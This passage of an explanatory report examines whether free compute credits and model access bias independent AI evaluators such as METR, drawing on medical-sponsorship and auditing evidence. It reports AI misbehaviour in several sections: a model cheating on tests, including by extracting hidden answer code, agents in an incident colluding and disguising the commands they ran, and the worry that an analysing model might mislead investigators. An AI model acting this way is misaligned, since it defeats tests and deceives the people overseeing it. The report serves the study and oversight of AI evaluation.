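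After its pledge, Anthropic formed a partnership with Accenture to build an evaluation business. The Illinois ban on financial interests could matter more for this partnership than for credits. If Anthropic owned part of such a business or had a right to some of its profits, it could not hire that business for its Illinois audit. A contract to pay only for evaluations would not create the same problem.

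The White House accord followed on 29 September. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported, but the accord is voluntary. It does not specify who would pay the auditor or whether a company could cover part of the cost with free computing. The evaluator with $400,000 in credits could probably serve as an external auditor under it without breaking any payment terms.

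For now, private agreements settle some of these details. Anthropic's and OpenAI's October and November agreements with evaluators cover access, publication and redaction, but not the value of any computing. California's agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs. By then, evaluators that want the designation may have worked for a year or more under contracts drafted without those criteria in mind.

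## Can free credits or access change what an evaluator reports?

Free credits and special access could change a report without anyone intending to mislead. An evaluator might soften a sentence to stay on good terms with a developer, or skip a test because it would have to pay for the tokens itself. METR staff have acknowledged that working relationships with AI companies affected two reports published in 2026, although they stand by the conclusions of both. It is much less clear whether free credits alone have ever changed a finding.

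Support could influence an evaluator in at least six ways. An evaluator that paid for its own tokens would avoid some of these influences, but not those that come from access or from the choice of model.

| Possible influence | Does it come from credits or access? | Would paying for the tokens remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that the developer will end the support | Both, but mainly access for a well-funded evaluator | Only the part due to credits |
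| Gratitude towards the developer | Both | In part |
| Choosing topics or models where usage is free | Both | Largely, for public models |
| Testing generous developers more thoroughly | Both | In part |
| The developer recognising the evaluator's account | Both | Only if the evaluator also hid its identity |
| Relying on the assessed company's model for analysis | Both | No |

### Fear of losing the support

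A developer that dislikes a report can stop giving the evaluator free credits or access. Without the credits, METR could probably buy its own tokens for public models, but a smaller evaluator might have to stop testing. Losing access is worse for either of them, because neither can buy a replacement.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, discuss this pressure in a footnote. They write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by its substantive claims and conclusions.

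Their reason was unselfish, since a gentler report on one incident might persuade companies to be open about several later ones, which could leave the public better off. But people who read the report to learn about OpenAI still get the gentler version and can't tell which sentences changed. The investigators would have faced the same pressure even if METR had paid for every token, because they needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence at all.

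METR acknowledged in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that working relationships had affected its process and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't check claims that were left out, so even if the conclusions are sound, the report could give readers a better impression of a company than the full evidence would.

A developer may also have a legal right to stop publication. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Two months later, the Hugging Face investigators changed their report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI.

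METR warned readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and said the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The warning concerns access and confidentiality, so an evaluator that bought its own tokens but signed the same agreement would have to give it too.

### Gratitude towards the developer

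People often return favours even when nobody asks them to. Credits for public models resemble a favour more than developers' other support does, because an evaluator can spend them on its own projects. METR has acknowledged that the free computing it receives encourages cordial relations with developers.

It is uncertain how grateful free credits make the people who write the reports. Staff do not receive the credits personally and may never see what they are worth. METR did not notice the theft of its credits for three weeks, so its staff were evidently not thinking about the credits' value every day. Gratitude towards individual people seems more likely. The Hugging Face investigators had access to nine OpenAI researchers, who made time to speak with them in some depth during an unusually busy period.

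Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* criticises METR for spending a "solid chunk" of a short summary on reassuring readers about OpenAI. METR had argued that because OpenAI detected and reported the model's overt misbehaviour, such as cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power.

The argument has a gap, because catching clumsy misbehaviour does not prove that a company can catch skilful misbehaviour. METR pointed this out itself, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary testing before release could not settle the matter. An evaluator might have written the reassuring passage out of gratitude, but one that had paid for everything might also have written it because it believed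 it.

### What evaluators choose to test

Free credits change which tests an evaluator can afford. At an illustrative price of $30,300 for one round of agent tests, an evaluator with $100,000 could pay for three rounds. If a developer supplied free credits, the evaluator could keep testing that developer's models until it ran out of staff time. The public would then learn more about those models than about others, even if every report was accurate.

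Credits do not fully explain which developers' models appear in METR's published evaluations. Apart from three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen, every model evaluation listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* was a partnership and covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. None covered an xAI model, although xAI also gives METR credits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have built many of the most capable models, so any evaluator would want to test them. METR also says that its evaluations are partly meant to pilot arrangements between developers and outside evaluators, which requires a willing developer. The three reports on Chinese models show that METR does not limit itself to developers that cooperate. A reader would need to see METR's internal plans, not just its published reports, to know what it would have tested with an unrestricted budget.

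Access also affects which questions an evaluator can answer. OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

The investigators found that it had. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to break into target programs using a specified weakness. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, but it also shifts some responsibility from the models to the test.

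The investigation did not cover some of the other questions METR had proposed, including whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR could not have answered these on its own even with more free tokens, because it could not directly search OpenAI's systems for evidence.

### Testing generous developers more thoroughly

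An evaluator can find more problems when a developer gives it more credits or access. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of their test runs. The evaluator can read the first model's private reasoning and catches 90% of the cheating. It can see only the second model's actions and catches half. It would report cheating rates of 9% and 5%, so the more open developer would look worse even though both models cheated equally often.

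OpenAI gave METR extensive access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. METR reported that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The high rate may mostly reflect the model's behaviour. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect cheating, and differences in access could affect how much of it testers detect.

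Free credits can affect a report by paying for more test runs, and higher rate limits let an evaluator finish those runs before a deadline. More runs may reveal more faults, so this support can work against the developer that supplies it. A developer that provides little may get a short report with few criticisms, which readers could mistake for a good result.

An evaluator could also interpret its findings more favorably when a developer has been open with it. In its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported an unflattering cheating rate and praised OpenAI's willingness to share information about internal incidents. It probably would have published neither about a company that had supplied nothing.

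### Whether the developer knows who is testing

The developer usually knows which account holds an evaluator's free credits. It could in principle give that account a more cautious version of the model, or use the evaluator's questions to train a later one. None of the METR reports discussed here alleges that a developer did either.

Test questions are valuable to developers. Bansal and Maini (2025) write in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that some developers have trained models on conversations from Chatbot Arena to improve their scores on the site, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An evaluator that runs secret questions on a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to train on them. Paying for tokens under the evaluator's own name would not solve this, and an anonymous account could help only with public models.

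The model may also recognise a test from its contents, even if the evaluator's identity is hidden. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. According to Transformer, Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The model might have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without mentioning it.

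### Using the assessed company's model as an analyst

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were instances of the same model, and nearly all the rest were instances of an internal research model. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents, which often managed large groups of other agents, searched for patterns and selected short passages for the investigators to read. The investigators tried to check the results by hand, but the passages were hard to understand without their context, and the agents' reports were long and often confusing. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

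Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. For example, the investigators had them search for transcripts in which an agent disguised its actions by making the record show one command while it ran another. The search found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases, including one involving the agent that founded the main message board. The investigators therefore expect the true share to be somewhat higher. They think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

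The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript it was reading. The investigators worry that its summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Excessive charity would make the incident look less serious, while overstating the agents' abilities and coordination would make it look more serious, so these concerns do not point to a simple bias in OpenAI's favour.

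A more serious possibility is that the model deliberately misled the investigators. During the incident, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents on activities they knew were unwanted. The investigators thought reading about this might make the analysing agents more likely to collude too. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

Bansal and Maini tested a milder form of this problem, in which a model judges work that resembles its own. They had two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer the same 10,000 instructions. They then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the answers they preferred.

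| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge chose the copy trained on its own answers more often than the other judge did. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" for each by dividing the difference between the judges by the sum of their choices:

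GPT-4o: (407 − 314) ÷ (407 + 314) = 12.9%

Claude: (489 − 396) ÷ (489 + 396) = 10.5%

Both percentages reflect the same difference of 93 answers, because each judge made 803 choices between the same two copies, so they aren't separate measurements of the two judges. The judges disagreed in the direction self-preference would predict, but the experiment doesn't show how much each was biased. If the copies were equally good, Claude was biased and GPT-4o hardly was. If the copy trained on Claude's answers was better, GPT-4o may have underrated it.

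The tasks also differed, since the experiment involved choosing the better of two answers, while the investigation involved searching records for misconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol was also mostly reading the work of another OpenAI model. The experiment supports a modest concern that similarity between an analysing model and its subject can affect the analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol would have been no more reliable as an analyst if the investigators had paid OpenAI $400,000 for the tokens. Free credits encourage evaluators to use the supplier's model by making it the cheapest choice, and access can leave them no alternative if the company won't let them send its confidential records to a competitor's system. The investigators also depended on access to a version of the model without its usual filters.

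### Findings that suppliers would not have wanted

METR has published findings that its suppliers presumably would have preferred not to see, such as the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheating affected METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so OpenAI did not get a reliable headline number.

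METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. Free tokens had little influence on this reassuring conclusion, which METR based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Anthropic also received a critical review. In February 2026, it argued that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

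METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. But evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix explaining the differences.

These examples make it hard to argue that free support prevents METR from criticising a developer, but they don't rule out other effects on what it reports. Suppose an evaluator finds ten unflattering facts and leaves out two because of its relationship with the company. Readers will see a critical report and may decide that the evaluator is fearless. METR's admission about the Frontier Risk Report shows that such omissions happen.

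Favourable findings are equally hard to interpret. The evaluator may have been lenient, or the model may be safe. Developers that expect a good result may also be more willing to invite evaluators, in which case support would be correlated with favourable reports even if it influenced no one.

A proper test would compare evaluators who examined the same model with and without the developer's support, preferably assigned at random. This would be hard to do because there are few evaluators and developers, and an evaluator without access could not examine an unreleased model. Credits would be easier to study than access, because a funder could pay for one team's tokens while the developer gave the other team the same number free.

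### Sponsored medical trials

Medicine has much more data, though little of it isolates the effect of free materials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of other studies reached a favourable conclusion, the second ratio would mean that about 80% of sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

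Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of bias and were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A relationship with a supplier could likewise affect what AI evaluators emphasise without changing their measurements.

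The review's figures compare industry sponsorship as a whole with other sponsorship. Sponsors may pay for a study, design it and employ its authors as well as supply the drug, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the free drug. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether supplying the drug was enough to make a trial industry-supported. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on planning trials, describes free trial drugs, equipment and services as indirect financial support.

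*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). This difference might arise because other funding reduces a company's influence, but companies might also prefer to pay alone for trials they expect to succeed.

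Control over publication may matter more than the amount of funding. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* examined 82 trials of one type of drug. Results favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder held the data and publishing rights, compared with 63% where it did not. The gap between fully and partly funded trials was smaller (79% compared with 69%). With only 82 trials, both gaps are uncertain, and neither proves that control or funding caused the results. But the pattern is a reason to examine redaction and approval rights before the value of the credits.

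### Small gifts to doctors

Even small gifts can be associated with a change in behaviour. DeJong and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, compared 2013 payment records with the prescriptions of 279,669 American doctors. They studied four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. About 95% of the payments for these drugs were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

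Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of the drugs studied were more likely to prescribe it over similar drugs than doctors who had received none. The odds were 1.18 times as high for rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and 2.18 times as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates.

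The study does not prove that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives may have visited doctors who already liked the drug. They also talked about the drug over the meal, so the information may have mattered as much as the food. Still, the results weaken the argument that a gift can be too small to matter. If a $20 meal could influence a doctor, we cannot rule out an influence on METR just by comparing $400,000 in credits with its budget.

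The comparison is weaker in other ways. A doctor eats the meal, whereas an evaluator's credits go to the organisation, and its staff earn no more for using them. Doctors also prescribe many times a day with little scrutiny, while several people may work on a published evaluation for weeks. The study is most relevant to gratitude and provides little evidence about special access.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

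The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor that measured its pollution. These auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did.

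The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

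Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, the difference was not due to cleaner plants choosing more honest auditors. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show what central payment would have achieved alone. Much of the improvement could have come from repeating the measurements.

The fear of non-renewal is the closest parallel to the old system in Gujarat, where a plant could replace an auditor whose readings it disliked. A developer can likewise decline to invite an evaluator back, even one that charges nothing, because the developer chooses who gets access. Replacing free credits with money from a common fund would copy the experiment's method of paying auditors, but if developers still chose their evaluators, it would leave out the experiment's other change, which was to stop plants from choosing their auditors.

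METR also differs from the Gujarat auditors because it does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses. Its donors and readers would probably react badly if they caught it publishing false measurements. The experiment therefore does not show that METR's findings are as unreliable as the Gujarat readings.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing free credits would help readers judge an evaluator, but disclosure can have side effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an estimation task with nearly 150 university students. Some students, the estimators, guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, the advisers, examined the jar more closely and suggested a value.

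The researchers paid some advisers for helping the estimator guess accurately, and these advisers suggested about $16 on average. They paid others more if the estimator guessed high. Those advisers suggested about $20 when the estimator did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when the estimator did.

Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the greater exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know about it. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so after giving fair warning, or because they expected estimators to discount their advice.

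AI evaluators work under different conditions from the advisers, who were students doing a brief task, had little reputation to protect, and earned more money directly from a higher guess. Evaluators do not get more free credits for writing something favourable, at least under the terms that OpenAI and Apollo Research have published. Experts can also examine an evaluator's methods and publish criticism, which the estimators could not do.

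The experiment is more relevant to how readers use a disclosure. An estimator who knew that the adviser earned more for a high guess still could not work out how many dollars to subtract. Someone who learns that METR used $400,000 in free credits has a similar problem, because the figure does not show whether the support affected any claims, or which ones. METR's statement that it left out unflattering claims is a more useful warning, because readers can learn from it what kind of distortion to look for.

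## Should free credits be called compensation?

Free credits are compensation only in some uses. Compensation is value given in return for work, so credits qualify only if they leave the evaluator better off and the developer gives them because of the evaluator's work. Credits used up in testing the developer's own model are given because of that work but leave the evaluator with little afterwards. Credits for general research leave the evaluator better off, but the developer may not ask for any particular work in return. People disagree about whether to call credits compensation partly because few credits clearly meet both conditions.

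### The case against

Testing a model requires running it, which uses tokens. When the test is over, the tokens are gone and the evaluator has only its findings. On this view, credits are test material, like the experimental drug that a manufacturer supplies for a trial, which isn't regarded as payment to the hospital.

Credits also do not benefit the people who write the report. METR's staff earn the same however many tokens they use, and METR cannot pay salaries with credits. In her appeal to donors, Barnes wrote that fundraising was to some degree limiting METR's recruitment, especially given the pay that AI companies were offering. METR could not use credits to match those offers.

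If the developer did not supply the credits, the evaluator would have to pay the company it was assessing. METR would have sent OpenAI about $400,000 of its donors' money to investigate an incident that OpenAI's agents had caused. At the hypothetical 60% margin used earlier, $240,000 of that would have been profit for OpenAI. It seems fairer for the company that creates a risk to pay for examining it.

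That is a good reason for the developer to bear the cost, but it does not settle whether the support is compensation. A company that pays an auditor also bears the cost of being examined, and the auditor's fee is plainly compensation. Evaluators would not be compromised much by buying the tokens themselves. Auditors may buy a client's products as ordinary customers, and a single purchase of $400,000 would give METR little reason to want OpenAI to prosper.

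A better argument is that the word "compensation" would hide a difference readers care about. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, according to NPR. If METR and Accenture are both said to "receive compensation from Anthropic", a reader can't tell that only Accenture bills Anthropic.

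### The case for

Even if an evaluator can't pay salaries with credits, they free up money that it can use for salaries. Suppose an evaluator has $2 million from donors and needs $300,000 in tokens. If it buys the tokens, it has $1.7 million left for staff. If a developer supplies them, it has the full $2 million. The developer has in effect added $300,000 to the staff budget, even though the money formally came from donors. This applies only to tokens the evaluator would otherwise have bought, since tokens it uses only because they are free save it nothing.

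The developer can also withdraw the credits, which gives it leverage over an evaluator, much as an employer has over a salaried employee. That leverage is one reason people distrust assessors employed by the company they assess.

In some projects the credits may be worth more than the labour. For the Hugging Face investigation, the comparison needs an assumption about how long the three investigators worked, on site and elsewhere. If each worked full-time for 30 days at a cost of $2,000 a day, the labour would have cost:

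3 investigators × 30 days × $2,000 = $180,000

The credits were worth more than twice that at list price. The cost of labour would have exceeded their value only at a day rate above $4,400. These day rates and working times are invented, but the result does not depend on their exact values.

Materials don't become pay just because they are expensive, though. The tiles for a roof can cost more than the roofer's labour, but a homeowner who buys the tiles has not paid the roofer with them. The calculation shows that credits may be the main resource in an investigation, which is a reason to tell readers about them whether or not they are called compensation.

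People who write about AI companies follow much stricter gift rules than evaluators do. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* limits gifts from companies or sources to about $50, so its reporters may keep a tote bag but not a free laptop, and the publication pays its own travel costs. The credits for the OpenAI investigation were worth 8,000 times that limit. But reporters can usually do their work without the gift, whereas the investigators needed some model to read the records in the time they had.

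Medical disclosure rules cover in-kind support whether or not it is pay, so they are good evidence that free credits are something of value received, but weaker evidence that they are compensation. The most direct support for the word is OpenAI's definition of compensation, which includes credits. An evaluator that receives credits from OpenAI may reject this definition, but it can hardly call it unreasonable for readers to use it.

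### Not compensation, but still an interest to disclose

Some evaluators avoid the question of whether credits are compensation by treating them separately from funding but still disclosing them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, defines "funding" as monetary donations or revenue, which excludes credits. Under a separate clause, Transluce may accept "non-monetary resources (such as compute credits)" that make an evaluation or related research cheaper. Transluce promises to disclose these resources in the research outputs where it uses them.

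Under this policy, someone who reads only one report should learn that a developer supplied credits for it. The policy covers related research as well as the test itself. But it doesn't commit the evaluator to disclosing the credits' value, and its yearly figure for dependence on developers counts only revenue. An evaluator with the same rules could get half its resources as credits and accurately report that 0% of its revenue came from AI companies.

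The policy's revenue figures show why credits may not be the most important item. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. Transluce could therefore have truthfully said that it had never been paid for an evaluation, even though 38% of its revenue came from employees of two companies it might assess.

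The middle view also fits how at least one developer describes independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Under that description, free credits matter to the extent that an evaluator relies on them, and the evaluator can assess that reliance without first deciding whether the credits are pay.

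METR currently takes a version of the same view, since it says it takes no funding from AI companies and mentions the free tokens in the same sentence. The weakness of this approach is that an evaluator could call credits "disclosable" and stop thinking about the problem. Credits would be disclosable whether they made up a tenth or half of an organisation's resources, but only the larger share would make it hard for the organisation to survive a quarrel with its supplier.

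### Five questions to ask about any support

Five questions help to distinguish the different cases that the term "credits" covers. Are the credits needed for this assessment? Can the evaluator use them for other work? Do they replace money the evaluator would have spent? Does receiving them depend on the evaluator's conduct or results? How large are they compared with the evaluator's budget?

The first two questions are about whether anything is left over once the assessment is done. The third is about whether the evaluator is better off. The fourth is about what the developer might expect in return. Its word "conduct" matters as much as "results", because a developer can reward an evaluator for being easy to deal with even without trying to influence the findings. The last question is about how much the evaluator has to lose.

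| Question | Access to an unreleased model | Credits for testing the giver's model | Credits for general research and engineering | Credits for assessing a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assessment need it? | Yes | Yes, up to the amount the tests require | No | It may need computing, but seldom from this supplier |
| Is it useful for other work? | Very little | Only what is left over | Yes | Yes |
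| Does it replace spending? | No, because nobody sells it | Yes, if the evaluator would have run the tests anyway | Yes, at least in part | Yes, at least in part |
| Does it depend on conduct or results? | Often on conduct, such as accepting publication terms | Not on results, where developers have published terms; renewal is up to the developer | Renewal is up to the developer | Renewal is up to the developer, which may gain if the rival looks bad |
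| How large is it? | It has no price to compare with a budget | Measurable for each project | Not public for METR | Not public for METR |
| Closest description | A condition of doing the work | Test material | Funding in kind | Funding in kind from an interested party |

Access to an unreleased model should not be called compensation. The evaluator needs it to do the work, can do little else with it, and saves no money by having it. It brings prestige, but so does a historian's admission to a closed archive, which is not usually considered payment. Access is still the form of support most likely to make an evaluator cautious, so readers should worry more about its terms than its value.

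Credits for testing the giver's model are test material as long as the amount is close to what the tests require. The OpenAI investigation fits this description fairly well. The investigators needed computing power to read the records, they were studying OpenAI's own incident, and nothing suggests they had a large balance left over. METR could reasonably say it took no payment for the work, provided it also disclosed the credits. If OpenAI had let METR keep a large unused balance, that balance would have been hard to distinguish from a fee.

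**Credits for general research and engineering** are much closer to money, because the evaluator doesn't need them to assess the company that gave them and can use them to replace spending across the whole organisation. At least some of METR's free tokens are of this kind. "Compensation" may still be the wrong word if METR owes nothing in return. "Funding in kind" is more accurate, and METR's claim not to have accepted funding from AI companies is true of these tokens only if "funding" means money.

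**Credits for assessing a rival.** An evaluator might use free credits for one company's model to write the software for testing a rival's model, or to grade the rival model's answers. The company that gave the credits then has a commercial interest in the rival's model doing badly. Readers are also least likely to look for this conflict, because they will check whether the evaluator has ties to the company being assessed and find none.

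Conflict rules do not always cover suppliers that compete with the provider of the tested system. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 asks whether that provider controls the evaluator, but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. He contrasts this with the joint rules of two American heart associations, which count a relationship as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. A panel member with such a relationship can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

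His example involves shares, not credits. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Free credits would give a rival less influence than a large shareholding, since they carry no vote or board seat. But they may be harder to notice, because they do not appear on any list of shareholders.

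One evaluator's credits can fall into several of these categories at once. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator $1 million in credits in a year. The evaluator spends $300,000 testing the developer's public models, $500,000 on its own research and software, and $200,000 assessing a rival:

($500,000 + $200,000) ÷ $1,000,000 = 70%

Under the five questions, 30% of the credits are test material and 70% are funding in kind. The $1 million in credits makes up 11% of the evaluator's total resources if it also has $8 million in cash, and half if it has $1 million in cash. An evaluator that doesn't record what it uses its tokens for can't calculate the 30/70 split, so it would be guessing at what to call the full $1 million.

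### The dispute over METR in autumn 2026

Most of the people who attacked METR's independence in September 2026 were not complaining about free credits. The dispute began after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September that named METR as an example of an evaluator to which AI companies could give access like an employee's. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), Anthropic had also just announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

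#### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Two days after the essay, the writer Kevin Bass called for a Congressional investigation in a post on X. Bass (2026) argues that METR depends on Anthropic's success because of where its donors' wealth comes from. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic stock into the foundation Good Ventures, which Bass describes as the overwhelming funder of a network of AI safety organisations. Bass concludes that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" because METR cannot risk harming Anthropic when its funders would suffer too.

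The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the post's claims. Parts of the post are plausible. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle and had put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion, which matches Bass's figure, but the true value may be lower because 0.8% is an upper limit. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't list Anthropic by name because it groups private investments together.

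The link from Good Ventures to METR is less clear. METR does not name Good Ventures or its associated grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, among the supporters on its About page. The list includes the Audacious Project, several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but it ends with "many others", so a gift from either is still possible. The claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is false if taken literally. At most, a donor with a large stake in Anthropic might support METR, directly or through others.

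Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Both replies answer the suggestion that someone is getting rich, but not fully Bass's main point. A foundation can give away more when its investments rise, even if nobody profits personally.

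METR's published policy does not settle the matter either. METR refuses donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction, and says independent funding is crucial to how it chooses its research and helps keep that research accurate. The policy would still let METR accept money from an outside investor with a large stake in a company it assesses. Bass's post does not mention free credits, and his argument would be the same if METR paid for every token it used.

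#### Personal and professional ties

The New York Post focused on the people involved. According to The Blaze, the Post reported that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. It also reported that Barnes was close to the effective altruism movement at university, and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and they have given a lot of money to research on AI risk.

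The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* also says that Amodei and Christiano lived in a group house, and that Holden Karnofsky, who later married Amodei's sister and now works at Anthropic, lived there too. These facts are evidence of a small social world, but they are weak evidence about METR's reports, since METR separated from Christiano's organisation in 2023. Having come from Oxford is even weaker evidence about the reports.

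Infobae reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned whether METR was fully independent, given its links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. Some critics went further and accused METR and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt competitors and open-source projects. Infobae found no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated strategy.

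METR's own disclosures are more useful than the Post's account. METR said that some people directly involved in an evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it worked out of a shared research centre that hosted some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR for its candour but thinks METR understates the problem. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to stand aside under similar rules.

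Finding people without such ties may be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Ties can be harmful even if they are common, and an evaluator can still keep particular people off particular assessments.

The most concrete example came later, in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosure. The answer was correct because the checklist asks only about current work. But a possible job at Anthropic is a much larger personal interest than free tokens, which nobody at METR can take home, so the job talks are far more relevant to what might influence that evaluator.

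#### The power to end the arrangement

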